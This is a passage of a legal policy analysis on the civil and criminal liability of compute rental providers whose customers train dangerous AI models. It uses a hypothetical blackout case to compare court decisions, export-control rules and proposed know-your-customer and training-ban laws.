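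Most of the family's complaint concerned what the companies had failed to do. The Court found no duty requiring communication services to cut off customers after discovering that the customers were using the service illegally. It added that breaking such a duty would not by itself amount to knowing and substantial assistance in the attack. If a future law required Harbor to shut down runs without permits, and Harbor ignored it, the blackout's victims would have to prove more than the violation to hold Harbor liable for aiding and abetting.

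The Court left room for suits against a supplier that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack is foreseeable. It cited *Direct Sales*, the morphine wholesaler case. People harmed by a model trained for a known terrorist group would argue that supplying 50,000 chips is more like selling morphine than providing a Twitter account.

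### Knowing that some dealers break the law

Mexico's government made a broader claim in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers who sold to traffickers working for the drug cartels. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun companies but allows them where a company "knowingly violated" a law on the sale or marketing of guns and so caused the harm (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done this by aiding the dealers' illegal sales.

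All nine justices rejected the argument. They had little doubt that some dealers sold illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale. It had accused every manufacturer of helping an unknown number of rogue dealers, and the Court held that such a general accusation needs evidence of pervasive and culpable help. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers supplied the cartels. Nor had it shown that they gave those dealers special treatment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) highlights Justice Kagan's statement that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer that it fails to make obey the law.

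The decision would help Harbor if it rented chips to a broker with dozens of tenants, knowing only that some of them probably ignored the permit law. It would help much less with Aster, which signed the contract directly and was the subject of an analyst's written warning. But the gang is separate from Aster, much as the cartels were separate from the manufacturers, so Harbor could know everything about Aster and nothing about the people who later use Aster's model.

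### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox Communications, an American internet provider, had far more specific information than the gun manufacturers. Record companies led by Sony hired a firm to trace illegal music sharing, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the internet connections used. Cox responded to repeated notices with warnings and temporary suspensions, and considered cutting a subscriber off permanently after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also produced messages in which Cox employees favoured keeping the revenue over acting on the notices. Cox replied that its system had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

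A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of 10,017 copyrighted works. The appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but upheld Cox's liability for contributing to infringement. It reasoned that a supplier is culpable enough if it provides a product to someone it knows is using it to infringe.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's decision. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider *induced* infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service was *tailored* to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

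Two earlier cases illustrate the rule. The file-sharing company Grokster could be liable for inducement because it promoted its software as a tool for copying music illegally. Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because people could also use it to record a programme and watch it later. Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor designed its service for it. Thomas wrote that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it cannot be enough for liability.

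Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that for more than 50 years, lower courts had held people liable if they knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. That was easier to prove than what the Supreme Court now requires. Harbor's indifferent account manager would have risked liability under the old test. Under the new one, a provider is not liable as long as its service has lawful uses and its staff do not promote the unlawful ones.

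Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out liability under the common law of aiding and abetting. She gave the example of a customer who says he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sign him up without risk. She also objected that the rule makes a 1998 statute pointless. The statute created a safe harbour, which protects internet companies from liability if they take specified steps, including having a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers. A company that faces no liability has no reason to earn that protection. Thomas answered that the statute only provides defences and never made anyone liable.

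Sotomayor would have allowed knowledge to prove intent in some cases. The common law treats someone who acts while substantially certain of a consequence as having intended it. On that view, a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, can be liable for aiding the shooting. Cox escaped liability because it knew which connections people had used but not who had used them, which could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

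### How much of this applies to rented chips

Harbor's lawyers would rely on *Cox* because chips have as many lawful uses as an internet connection, and Harbor never encouraged Aster to train without a permit or to release a dangerous model. They would also point out that the Court rejected the suits against suppliers in all these cases. In *Cox* it did so after a jury had sided with the plaintiffs, and the other cases never reached a jury.

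The victims' lawyers could argue that *Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, which does not mention liability for other people's infringement, and that the majority was reluctant to extend what earlier courts had added to it. They could also argue that suits over a blackout would mostly arise under state common law, where state courts make their own rules and may consider the Supreme Court's reasoning but need not follow it. Still, Ochoa predicts that defendants in trademark cases will try to rely on *Cox*, and compute providers would surely do the same.

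Harbor's situation also differs from Cox's. Cox has about six million subscribers, and the notices it received identified a connection that a whole dormitory might share. Harbor negotiated one $216 million contract with a named company and can monitor the chips as they run. Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox therefore does not apply to Harbor. If Aster's founder confessed over lunch, her approach would let a jury find that Harbor intended to aid the permit offence. It still would not make Harbor responsible for the blackout unless somebody at Harbor was practically certain that an attack would follow.

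Third, Congress can change the standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could define how much knowledge is enough, what counts as a material contribution and which evidence proves intent. Congress wrote "knowingly" in the 2016 terrorism law, but the Court read the law in light of the common law and required culpable participation in the attack. So drafters who want knowledge to be enough to make a chip rental provider liable would do better to say exactly which fact the provider must know, and that ordinary commercial terms are no defence.

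English criminal courts can convict a supplier who knows what the buyer is doing and does not care, but that is not enough for civil liability. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords refused to hold a maker of twin-deck tape recorders liable for its customers' illegal copying. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015) that a helper shares liability for a wrong only if the two people were acting on a common plan. Harbor's manager could therefore be guilty of assisting Aster's permit offence without being liable to anyone Aster injured.

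### Cisco and the Golden Shield

None of the companies discussed so far had built anything especially for the wrongdoer, but Cisco Systems was accused of doing so. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that let the Chinese authorities identify, arrest and torture them. Their complaint described meetings between Cisco's chief executive and Chinese leaders, and marketing material that offered to help with the campaign against Falun Gong. Engineers in California allegedly kept supporting and upgrading the system for years.

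The victims sued under two federal statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring claims in federal court for violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture, and one plaintiff used it against two Cisco executives.

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco under both statutes. Justice Barrett wrote for six justices that the 1789 statute only gives courts jurisdiction, and that courts may not create new rights to sue under it. Victims therefore cannot use it to sue a torturer or anyone who helped the torturer. The 1991 Act does create a right to sue, but Barrett concluded that it does not cover aiding and abetting because the text does not mention it. Only Justice Sotomayor would have ruled for the victims on this point. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with the result,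 but not that Congress must use particular words to allow such suits.

Cisco had also asked the Court to decide whether a helper under the 1789 statute must act with purpose or whether knowledge is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported Cisco, lists this as the second of three questions in the case. The Court did not answer this question because the justices decided that the claim did not exist, and no separate opinion settled it either.

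The question also mattered in an earlier civil counterpart to van Anraat's prosecution. In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), Kurdish victims of Iraq's gas attacks sued an American company that had sold thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient. The Fourth Circuit required purpose and rejected the suit because the victims asserted, without supporting facts, that the company wanted the attacks to happen. The Ninth Circuit later accepted knowledge in Cisco's case, but after the Supreme Court's decision, neither group of plaintiffs could sue under the 1789 statute.

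Under the decision, federal courts would be unlikely to let victims sue a provider over a violation of a compute law unless Congress had written that right into the law. If Congress prohibited certain training runs and said nothing about suppliers, federal prosecutors could still charge Harbor as an accomplice, because a general statute covers helpers in every federal crime. No general statute does the same for civil suits, so the people injured would have to rely on state law.

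### Harbor's own carelessness

Victims can sue Harbor for ordinary negligence under state law without showing that it joined in anyone else's wrong. They have to show that Harbor owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injuries. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, even without a contract. The article is about AI developers, who may also face strict liability in some cases. Applied to Harbor, the duty would cover the families of people who froze and the owners of flooded buildings. Shops that lost a week's sales but suffered no physical damage would usually have no claim.

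Harbor would deny that it owed these strangers a duty. Under the traditional rule, nobody has to control another person's behavior, or protect third parties from it, without a special relationship to that person or to the potential victim. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realizes, or by professional standards should realize, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

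Like a therapist, Harbor has some ability to prevent harm, since it deals with Aster directly and can stop the run at any time. But the psychologist knew of a threat to one woman, while Harbor at most suspects a danger to the public. Phone companies and landlords can also cut off their customers, but courts seldom hold them liable for what those customers do.

The victims would reply that they do not need an exception, because Harbor supplied the chips and someone whose own conduct creates a risk normally owes a duty of care. The outcome could depend largely on whether a judge sees Harbor as having failed to stop Aster or as having equipped it.

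Gun litigation shows how a judge might limit such a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The judges worried about limitless liability and about the long chain from manufacturer to distributor to dealer to several later owners. They indicated that they might decide differently if evidence showed that particular dealers supplied the illegal market. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement among the states over the misuse of AI models.

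A narrower doctrine, *negligent entrustment*, makes someone liable for supplying a thing to a person who is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court applied it to a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot and paralysed his former girlfriend. The federal statute that shields the gun industry still allows these claims against sellers.

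Under the *Restatement*, liability depends on whether the supplier knew or had "reason to know" that the recipient was dangerous. A supplier has reason to know if it already has information from which a reasonable person would draw that conclusion. This standard does not require the supplier to look for more information. Under ordinary negligence, Harbor can also be at fault for not asking.

Negligent entrustment therefore fits the recklessness version of the case, in which the manager had read the analyst's note, but it is a weak claim in the negligence version, in which staff knew only that a young company had placed a large order. Even the note concerns only a permit, so its weight depends on what the permit office does. If the office examines safety plans, the note suggests that Aster is dangerous, because Aster may be avoiding that examination. If the permit is a formality, the note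 is weak evidence of danger.

Harbor might also object that it never handed over the chips, which stayed in its own building. But a related rule in the *Restatement* covers people who let others use things that remain under their control. It applies if they *should* know of the danger, which can include a duty to find out. Because Harbor kept control of the chips, it may face a stricter test than a company that sells them.

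To decide what a reasonable provider would have done, judges and juries look at industry practice and safety laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts treat ignoring industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, and breaking a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence. The industry's checks on customers are largely informal, so the victims would have few standards to hold Harbor to. A law requiring providers to verify customers would give them one, but only if its purpose was to prevent this kind of harm and not, say, money laundering.

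### The gang's decision to attack

The victims must then prove that Harbor's carelessness caused the blackout. Suppose Harbor should have asked Aster to show a permit. If it had, Aster might have obtained one and trained the same model, or gone to a competitor that didn't ask. Either way, the blackout would still have happened, so Harbor's failure to ask would not have caused it. The victims would answer that few companies can supply 50,000 chips at once, and that a careful permit office would have demanded safeguards. They would also need evidence that the gang used Aster's model and could not have caused the blackout with another one. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that victims of an attack may not even know that AI was involved.

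Harbor also argues that the gang's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts call such an act an intervening or superseding cause. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing brought a comparable suit, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), alleging that a manufacturer had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertiliser. One of the bombers bought 4,000 pounds of it from a farm cooperative in Kansas. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the manufacturer could not have foreseen that someone would use its product to blow up a building. The makers of fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing won a similar case.

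Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend more favorable to victims, in which a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They argue that misuse of AI is hard to call unforeseeable when experts and AI companies keep warning of it. Under the *Restatement*, a criminal act also does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent, so a hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked is not excused when a burglar robs them.

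Those warnings concern AI in general, though, and the fertiliser makers also knew that people could make bombs from their product. Harbor's defence would be strongest if it had only the general warnings that every provider has read. It would be much weaker if Aster had publicly refused to test its model, or if an earlier Aster model had already helped criminals attack a utility. The fertiliser cases also involved sales of an everyday product through intermediaries. A court may be less forgiving of a seller that dealt with the customer face to face over three months.

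### When the damage is larger than the company

Winning may not bring the victims much money. Suppose the blackout did $20 billion of damage, and Harbor has assets worth $3 billion and $500 million of insurance. Even if the victims received all of it, they would recover 17.5% of their losses. In practice they would get less, because specialised chip-rental firms often borrow against their chips, and in a bankruptcy those lenders have first claim on the chips, ahead of injured people.

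Because Aster has little money, Harbor may have to pay more than its share of the damages. Some states can make any defendant pay the whole sum if the others cannot, so a provider that was 10 per cent to blame might owe everything. Other states limit each defendant to its share, which leaves the victims to bear the loss that Aster and the gang should have paid for. A hyperscaler such as Microsoft or Amazon could pay a judgment many times larger than one that would bankrupt Harbor. The threat of a lawsuit therefore grows with the damage for the largest providers, but for smaller ones it stops growing once the damages exceed the value of the company.

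Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. If Aster's contract had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the $20 billion blackout, the expected damage would be $20 million. Harbor's owners have only $3 billion to lose, so their expected loss would be $3 million. Judges sometimes reduce the threat of liability further by refusing to impose "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability for very large disasters.

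Suits against suppliers can take years, and the supplier may be bankrupt by the end. Families of children and teachers murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington, which made the rifle, and Connecticut's highest court let them go ahead with a claim about its marketing. The case settled for $73 million in 2022, after about seven years. Remington was bankrupt by then, and its insurers paid. The Falun Gong members who sued Cisco in 2011 lost in 2026 without a trial.

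Insurance could pay victims more if the law required companies to carry enough of it. Congress did this for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance with a cap on what operators owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI developers to carry insurance, but doubt that insurers could easily price such a large and uncertain risk. Insurers would have the same trouble insuring a compute provider, which knows less about the model than the developer does.

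## Which standard do rules and bills aimed at compute providers use?

The United States has no statute on when a compute provider is liable for a customer's dangerous model, so the victims of the blackout had to sue under ordinary tort law. Regulators and legislators have written narrower measures. The main one in force is an export rule that depends on what a chip supplier knows about the company using the chips. Most of the proposals would instead require providers to identify and report on large customers, so a provider could violate them by failing to check a customer who was doing nothing wrong. The harshest proposals would ban some training runs, and complicity law would then largely determine how far the ban applied to the provider.

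### The export rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). But BIS had issued an opinion in January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a data centre in another country.

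The new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, narrows that gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental, without withdrawing the 2009 opinion. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will provide significant computing power to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a listed country such as China. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the access can be direct or indirect, so a broker between the data centre and the Chinese company does not remove the need for a licence. Officials decide applications case by case.

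The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance equals about 760 H100s. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation, and an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

A cluster of 760 chips is small by the standards of the largest developers. At $2 per chip per hour, it costs about $3.3 million for 90 days. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, it would need more than ten years to reach the invented permit law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Harbor's 50,000 chips are about 66 times the export threshold.

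The rule counts chips across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Harbor could not avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips across three connected sites. But if two unconnected providers each rented 700 H100s to the customer, neither would cross the threshold.

Suppose Harbor owns a data centre in Sweden and bought the chips in 2025 for European customers. In 2027 it rents 50,000 of them to Aster, whose ultimate parent turns out to be headquartered in Shenzhen. The chips' use has changed even though they haven't moved, and the rule requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty applies even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original export.

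If the same chips were in Texas, Harbor would probably not need a licence under this rule. The export regulations treat a change of use as a transfer only when it happens inside a foreign country, and BIS refers to overseas data centres in its summary. The same training run for a Chinese customer can therefore fall under the rule if the chips are in Sweden but not if they are in the United States.

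The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption is hard for a provider to apply because it depends on what the customer is computing. Harbor can see that a cluster is busy but can't easily tell a shopping recommender from a language model, so it would have to rely on what the customer declares.

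Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies from the listed countries when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". For a chip-rental firm, losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. Morrison Foerster also says some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals of this kind were lawful are contestable.

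### What export law means by "knowledge"

In the invented permit law, Harbor's manager knew about the missing permit because Aster's founder mentioned it over lunch. Export law requires less than that for knowledge. As of August 2026, BIS regulations define knowledge to include certainty that a circumstance exists and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University's law school, describes awareness of a high probability as an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

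Export law's definition of knowledge resembles the Model Penal Code's but is wider. The Code's high-probability rule applies only to facts that already exist, whereas export law also covers what will probably happen, such as a data centre taking on a Chinese customer next year. The export definition has no exception like the Code's for someone who sincerely believes that the suspicious fact is false. It also doesn't require deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, which the Supreme Court required in *Global-Tech*.

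Suppose the question is whether Harbor's manager knew about Aster's Shenzhen parent, rather than the missing permit. If Harbor's analyst estimates a one-in-three chance that Aster has a Chinese parent, and the manager signs, the manager is reckless but doesn't have "knowledge" in the export sense. If the estimate is nine in ten, the manager does have knowledge, even if nobody at Harbor hid or avoided anything. Estimates in between are harder to classify because "high probability" has no fixed percentage.

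The definition treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the same term. It then requires actual awareness of a high probability, which suggests that the standard is not close to negligence. A provider's lawyer would conclude otherwise if they gave "reason to know" the meaning it has in negligent entrustment.

BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a lower standard, which would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and added a "reasonable person" test. A company that thought a fact was 60% likely would then have counted as knowing it. A company might also have counted as knowing something that never occurred to its staff, if a reasonable company would have realised it. The proposal paired the lower standard with a safe harbour. The August 2026 definition contains neither "more likely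 than not" nor "reasonable person".

In the November rule, BIS sets a knowledge standard and also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It presents this as part of complying with the licence requirement, not as a separate offence with its own fine. If Harbor never asks who owns Aster, an official would still have to show that someone at Harbor was aware of a high probability that the owner was Chinese. But the official could cite Harbor's failure to ask, together with any red flags in the file, as evidence of willful avoidance.

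As BIS describes the rule, the mental state for each fact is as follows.

| Fact | To breach the rule and owe a fine | To commit a crime |
|---|---|---|
| The chips will go to, or stay in, a data centre serving this customer | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| The customer gets more than 12 million units of processing performance | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country | Knowledge | Knowledge |
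| The transaction needs a licence and has none | None | Awareness that the conduct is unlawful |
| The customer's model is dangerous | Not part of the rule | Not part of the rule |

### Fines without fault and crimes that require willfulness

The difference between the last two columns comes from the statute behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, the Commerce Department may fine a company for any violation, and the clause contains no mental-state requirement. Lawyers therefore often call civil export liability strict. That is only partly true of the remote-access rule, because a provider violates it only if it has "knowledge" of the customer. The provider doesn't need to know about the rule, so Harbor could be fined even if its managers had never heard of section 744.24.

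Another part of the November rule is an example of full strict liability. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert them. Chips going to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. The licence requirement depends on where the chips are going and who receives them, not on what anyone knows, so an exporter that ships to a Malaysian company without a licence breaks the rule even if it only misread its own paperwork.

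Criminal liability requires more, because the U.S. Code punishes a person who "willfully" commits, attempts or conspires to commit a violation. Courts generally read that word as requiring that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The clause also covers anyone who "aids and abets", without repeating "willfully". A prosecutor could argue that a helper can therefore be convicted with a less culpable state of mind than the main offender, but courts would more likely apply the usual rule that an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed.

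A company's civil fine can be much larger than its criminal fine. The civil fine can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government generally adjusts the maximum for inflation every year, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* page. If the transaction is Harbor's $216 million contract, the maximum is $432 million, compared with a criminal fine of $1 million. A convicted company may also have to forfeit the proceeds and any property it used to commit the violation, which could include the chips. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from exporting, and it may consider culpability when it sets a fine, so a company's state of mind can affect the amount even where it is irrelevant to liability.

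The same section also forbids several kinds of help, each with its own mental state:

- **Servicing an item with knowledge of a violation.** Nobody may store, use, sell, lend, finance or "otherwise service" a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A data-centre landlord that houses a tenant's smuggled chips, and knows that they are smuggled, breaks this rule without having exported anything.
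- **Permitting a violation.** Nobody may "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a forbidden act. This text names no mental state, and "permit" is much wider than anything in the complicity cases. An official could apply it to a provider that owned the chips and looked on.
- **Failing to correct a statement.** A company that has told the Commerce Department something must notify it in writing once it receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that the facts have changed. That is a negligence standard. If Harbor applied for its Swedish licence by stating that it served only European customers, it would have to correct the statement as soon as a prudent company would have realised that Aster was Chinese.
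- **Acting with intent to evade.** This one requires purpose, and would fit a provider that split a customer's order between shell companies to keep each below 760 chips.

Drafters of a compute law could borrow any of these. The clause on servicing an item is the most useful model for punishing indifferent suppliers, because it makes knowing help a violation in itself, even if the supplier does not share the customer's aims. It also does not depend on the disputed case law about accomplices.

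### When the model itself is the concern

The remote-access rule covers a Chinese firm's weather model, but an earlier policy is closer to targeting dangerous training runs. In May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers may need a licence when they have "knowledge" that someone will use an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The warning concerned chips that infrastructure companies use to train such models.

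Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary, lists the three situations. A company may need a licence to export chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train models for companies from those countries. It may also need one when chips already abroad change to that use. Finally, American citizens and companies may need one to provide "support, by contract, service or employment" if they know it will assist such training. The last situation matters most to Harbor because it concerns the service rather than the movement of chips, so it could apply to an American provider with machines in Texas.

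Here "knowledge" includes knowing what someone will do with the finished model, which is the fact providers are least able to discover. Harbor would have to be aware of a high probability that Aster's model was for a weapons programme or a military intelligence agency. Neither an order for 50,000 chips nor Harbor's readings of power use would show that. Officials would realistically have a case only if the customer was a known military body or if someone had told Harbor what the model was for.

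### Customer checks for cloud companies

A know-your-customer duty requires a provider to investigate its customers, which avoids the difficulty of proving what the provider knew. Egan and Heim proposed one for compute providers in 2023, adapting the checks that banks make on their clients. They argued that rented compute is easier to control than sold chips, since a provider can limit how much a customer gets and suspend access at any time. Under their proposal, the government would set a compute threshold that keeps pace with the most advanced models, write clear instructions for providers, build a staff able to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

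The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 drew on two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to address foreign hackers who rent American servers to hide their attacks. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, added the training of large AI models. Trump revoked the second order in 2025 but not the first. The department has not finalized the proposal.

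The proposal contains two duties with different mental-state requirements. One is to run a *customer identification programme*. Providers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, verify the identity of the customer and its real owners, and certify every year that they had done so. A provider that failed to do this would be in breach whatever it believed about its customers. As a kind of safe harbour, the department could exempt providers that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of their services.

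The reporting duty would require a provider to tell the department about any transaction with a foreign person that results, or *could* result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The provider would have 15 days from the transaction, or from gaining "knowledge" of it. This appears to be a knowledge standard, but the word "could" reduces what the provider has to know. If Aster were foreign, the duty would apply once Harbor's staff knew of a contract that made training such a model possible, even if they did not know that Aster was training one. An order for 50,000 chips plainly makes it possible.

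The proposal relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. The Act's penalties resemble those of export law. Civil fines require no proof of willfulness, and willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The provider's liability would not depend on what a foreign customer did with its model. The proposal does not cover American customers, so Harbor could skip every other check on Aster once it had established that Aster was American.

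A January 2026 BIS rule requires companies seeking certain licences to export advanced chips to China to show that the buyer will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must also examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the rule caps a company's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume it ships to American customers.

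The European Union has put no comparable duty on companies that rent out chips. Its AI Act places the obligations for large general-purpose models on their developers, including documenting how much compute the training used. A European regulator that wanted to know about Aster's run would therefore ask Aster rather than its compute provider.

### California's and Massachusetts' duties for cluster operators

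California's Senate Bill 1047 is best known for the duties it would have placed on developers, but one of its sections dealt with compute providers. It applied to anyone operating a *computing cluster*, defined as machines joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator needed written policies for doing the following:

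1. Identify the customer, its means and source of payment, and its business purpose.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale.
3. Keep records of the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, and of when it did so.
4. Keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.
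5. Be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

Under the bill, an operator could have been in breach without knowing, suspecting or overlooking anything about a particular customer. It would have been in breach if it lacked the written policies, even if all its customers did harmless work. If it had good policies and a customer deceived it, it would probably not have been in breach. The nearest equivalent in the Harbor case is therefore negligence about procedures, not about the model.

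The penalties were small. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The maximum for a first violation would be 0.02 per cent of the rent in Aster's contract. The bill's heaviest penalties applied only to developers whose models caused deaths or serious damage, not to cluster operators.

Harbor might not have been subject to the duties. H100s perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Harbor's 50,000 chips have a theoretical maximum of 5 × 10¹⁹, half the bill's minimum. The chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format, which would put Harbor almost exactly at the minimum, and the bill did not specify a format. Yet in 90 days the same chips would take Aster well past 10²⁶ FLOP, the bill's threshold for a covered model. A definition based on operations per second can therefore exclude a smaller cluster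 that runs long enough to train a covered model.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. A Massachusetts bill, Senate Docket 1909, would also place duties on the operators of computing clusters, but the state has not enacted it.

### Federal bills and Microsoft's proposal

In April 2024 four senators, led by Mitt Romney, published a framework for preventing AI from helping people build biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It would have required companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware to report large purchases and heavy use to a federal body, and to vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced that December, turned this approach into a bill that would have created a review office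 in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Unlike the 2024 Commerce proposal, the framework covered domestic as well as foreign customers, with special attention to foreign ones. That difference would determine whether Harbor had to look into Aster at all. The framework also called for action at a different point. A duty to report large purchases and usage gives the government information whether or not the provider finds them suspicious, so nobody later has to argue about what the provider's staff thought.

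The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, relies on voluntary reporting, so a provider would break no duty under it by reporting nothing, whatever it has noticed. Voluntary reports can still affect liability under other laws. If Harbor wrote to the government that Aster probably had a Chinese parent and then kept the chips running, the letter would be strong evidence of "knowledge" under the export rule. If Harbor cut Aster off instead, the letter would help its defence.

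In December 2026 Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers, called for mandatory screening of customers. The company has commercial as well as safety reasons to want this, because a mandatory duty would also bind its smaller competitors, some of which can less easily afford to investigate customers. Its support still weakens the objection that providers could not carry out such checks. But it leaves open what should happen to a provider that screens badly. Penalties could range from strict-liability fines for a missing form to prison for knowingly accepting a false one.

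### Bans on superintelligence and limits on large runs

None of the measures so far would make Aster's training run a crime in itself. Sanders and Casar introduced a much more drastic proposal in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). It would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and allow the dissolution of companies. Congress has not passed it.

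If a ban on training dangerous models carried criminal penalties, it would supply the underlying offence that complicity law lacks today. A provider could then be prosecuted as an accomplice, even if the ban were addressed only to developers. Prosecutors would need to prove the intent that *Rosemond* and *Peoni* require. A provider that invested in the project would be at risk of conviction. The liability of a provider that knew about the project and did not care would be uncertain, because the Supreme Court left open in *Rosemond* whether knowledge combined with indifference is enough.

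When a criminal statute mentions no mental state, courts normally presume that Congress meant to require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal, especially when the sentence is long. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court applied that presumption to a man whose rifle someone had modified to fire automatically, so prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire that way. The same presumption would protect a developer that did not know it was developing superintelligence, unless Congress clearly chose strict liability.

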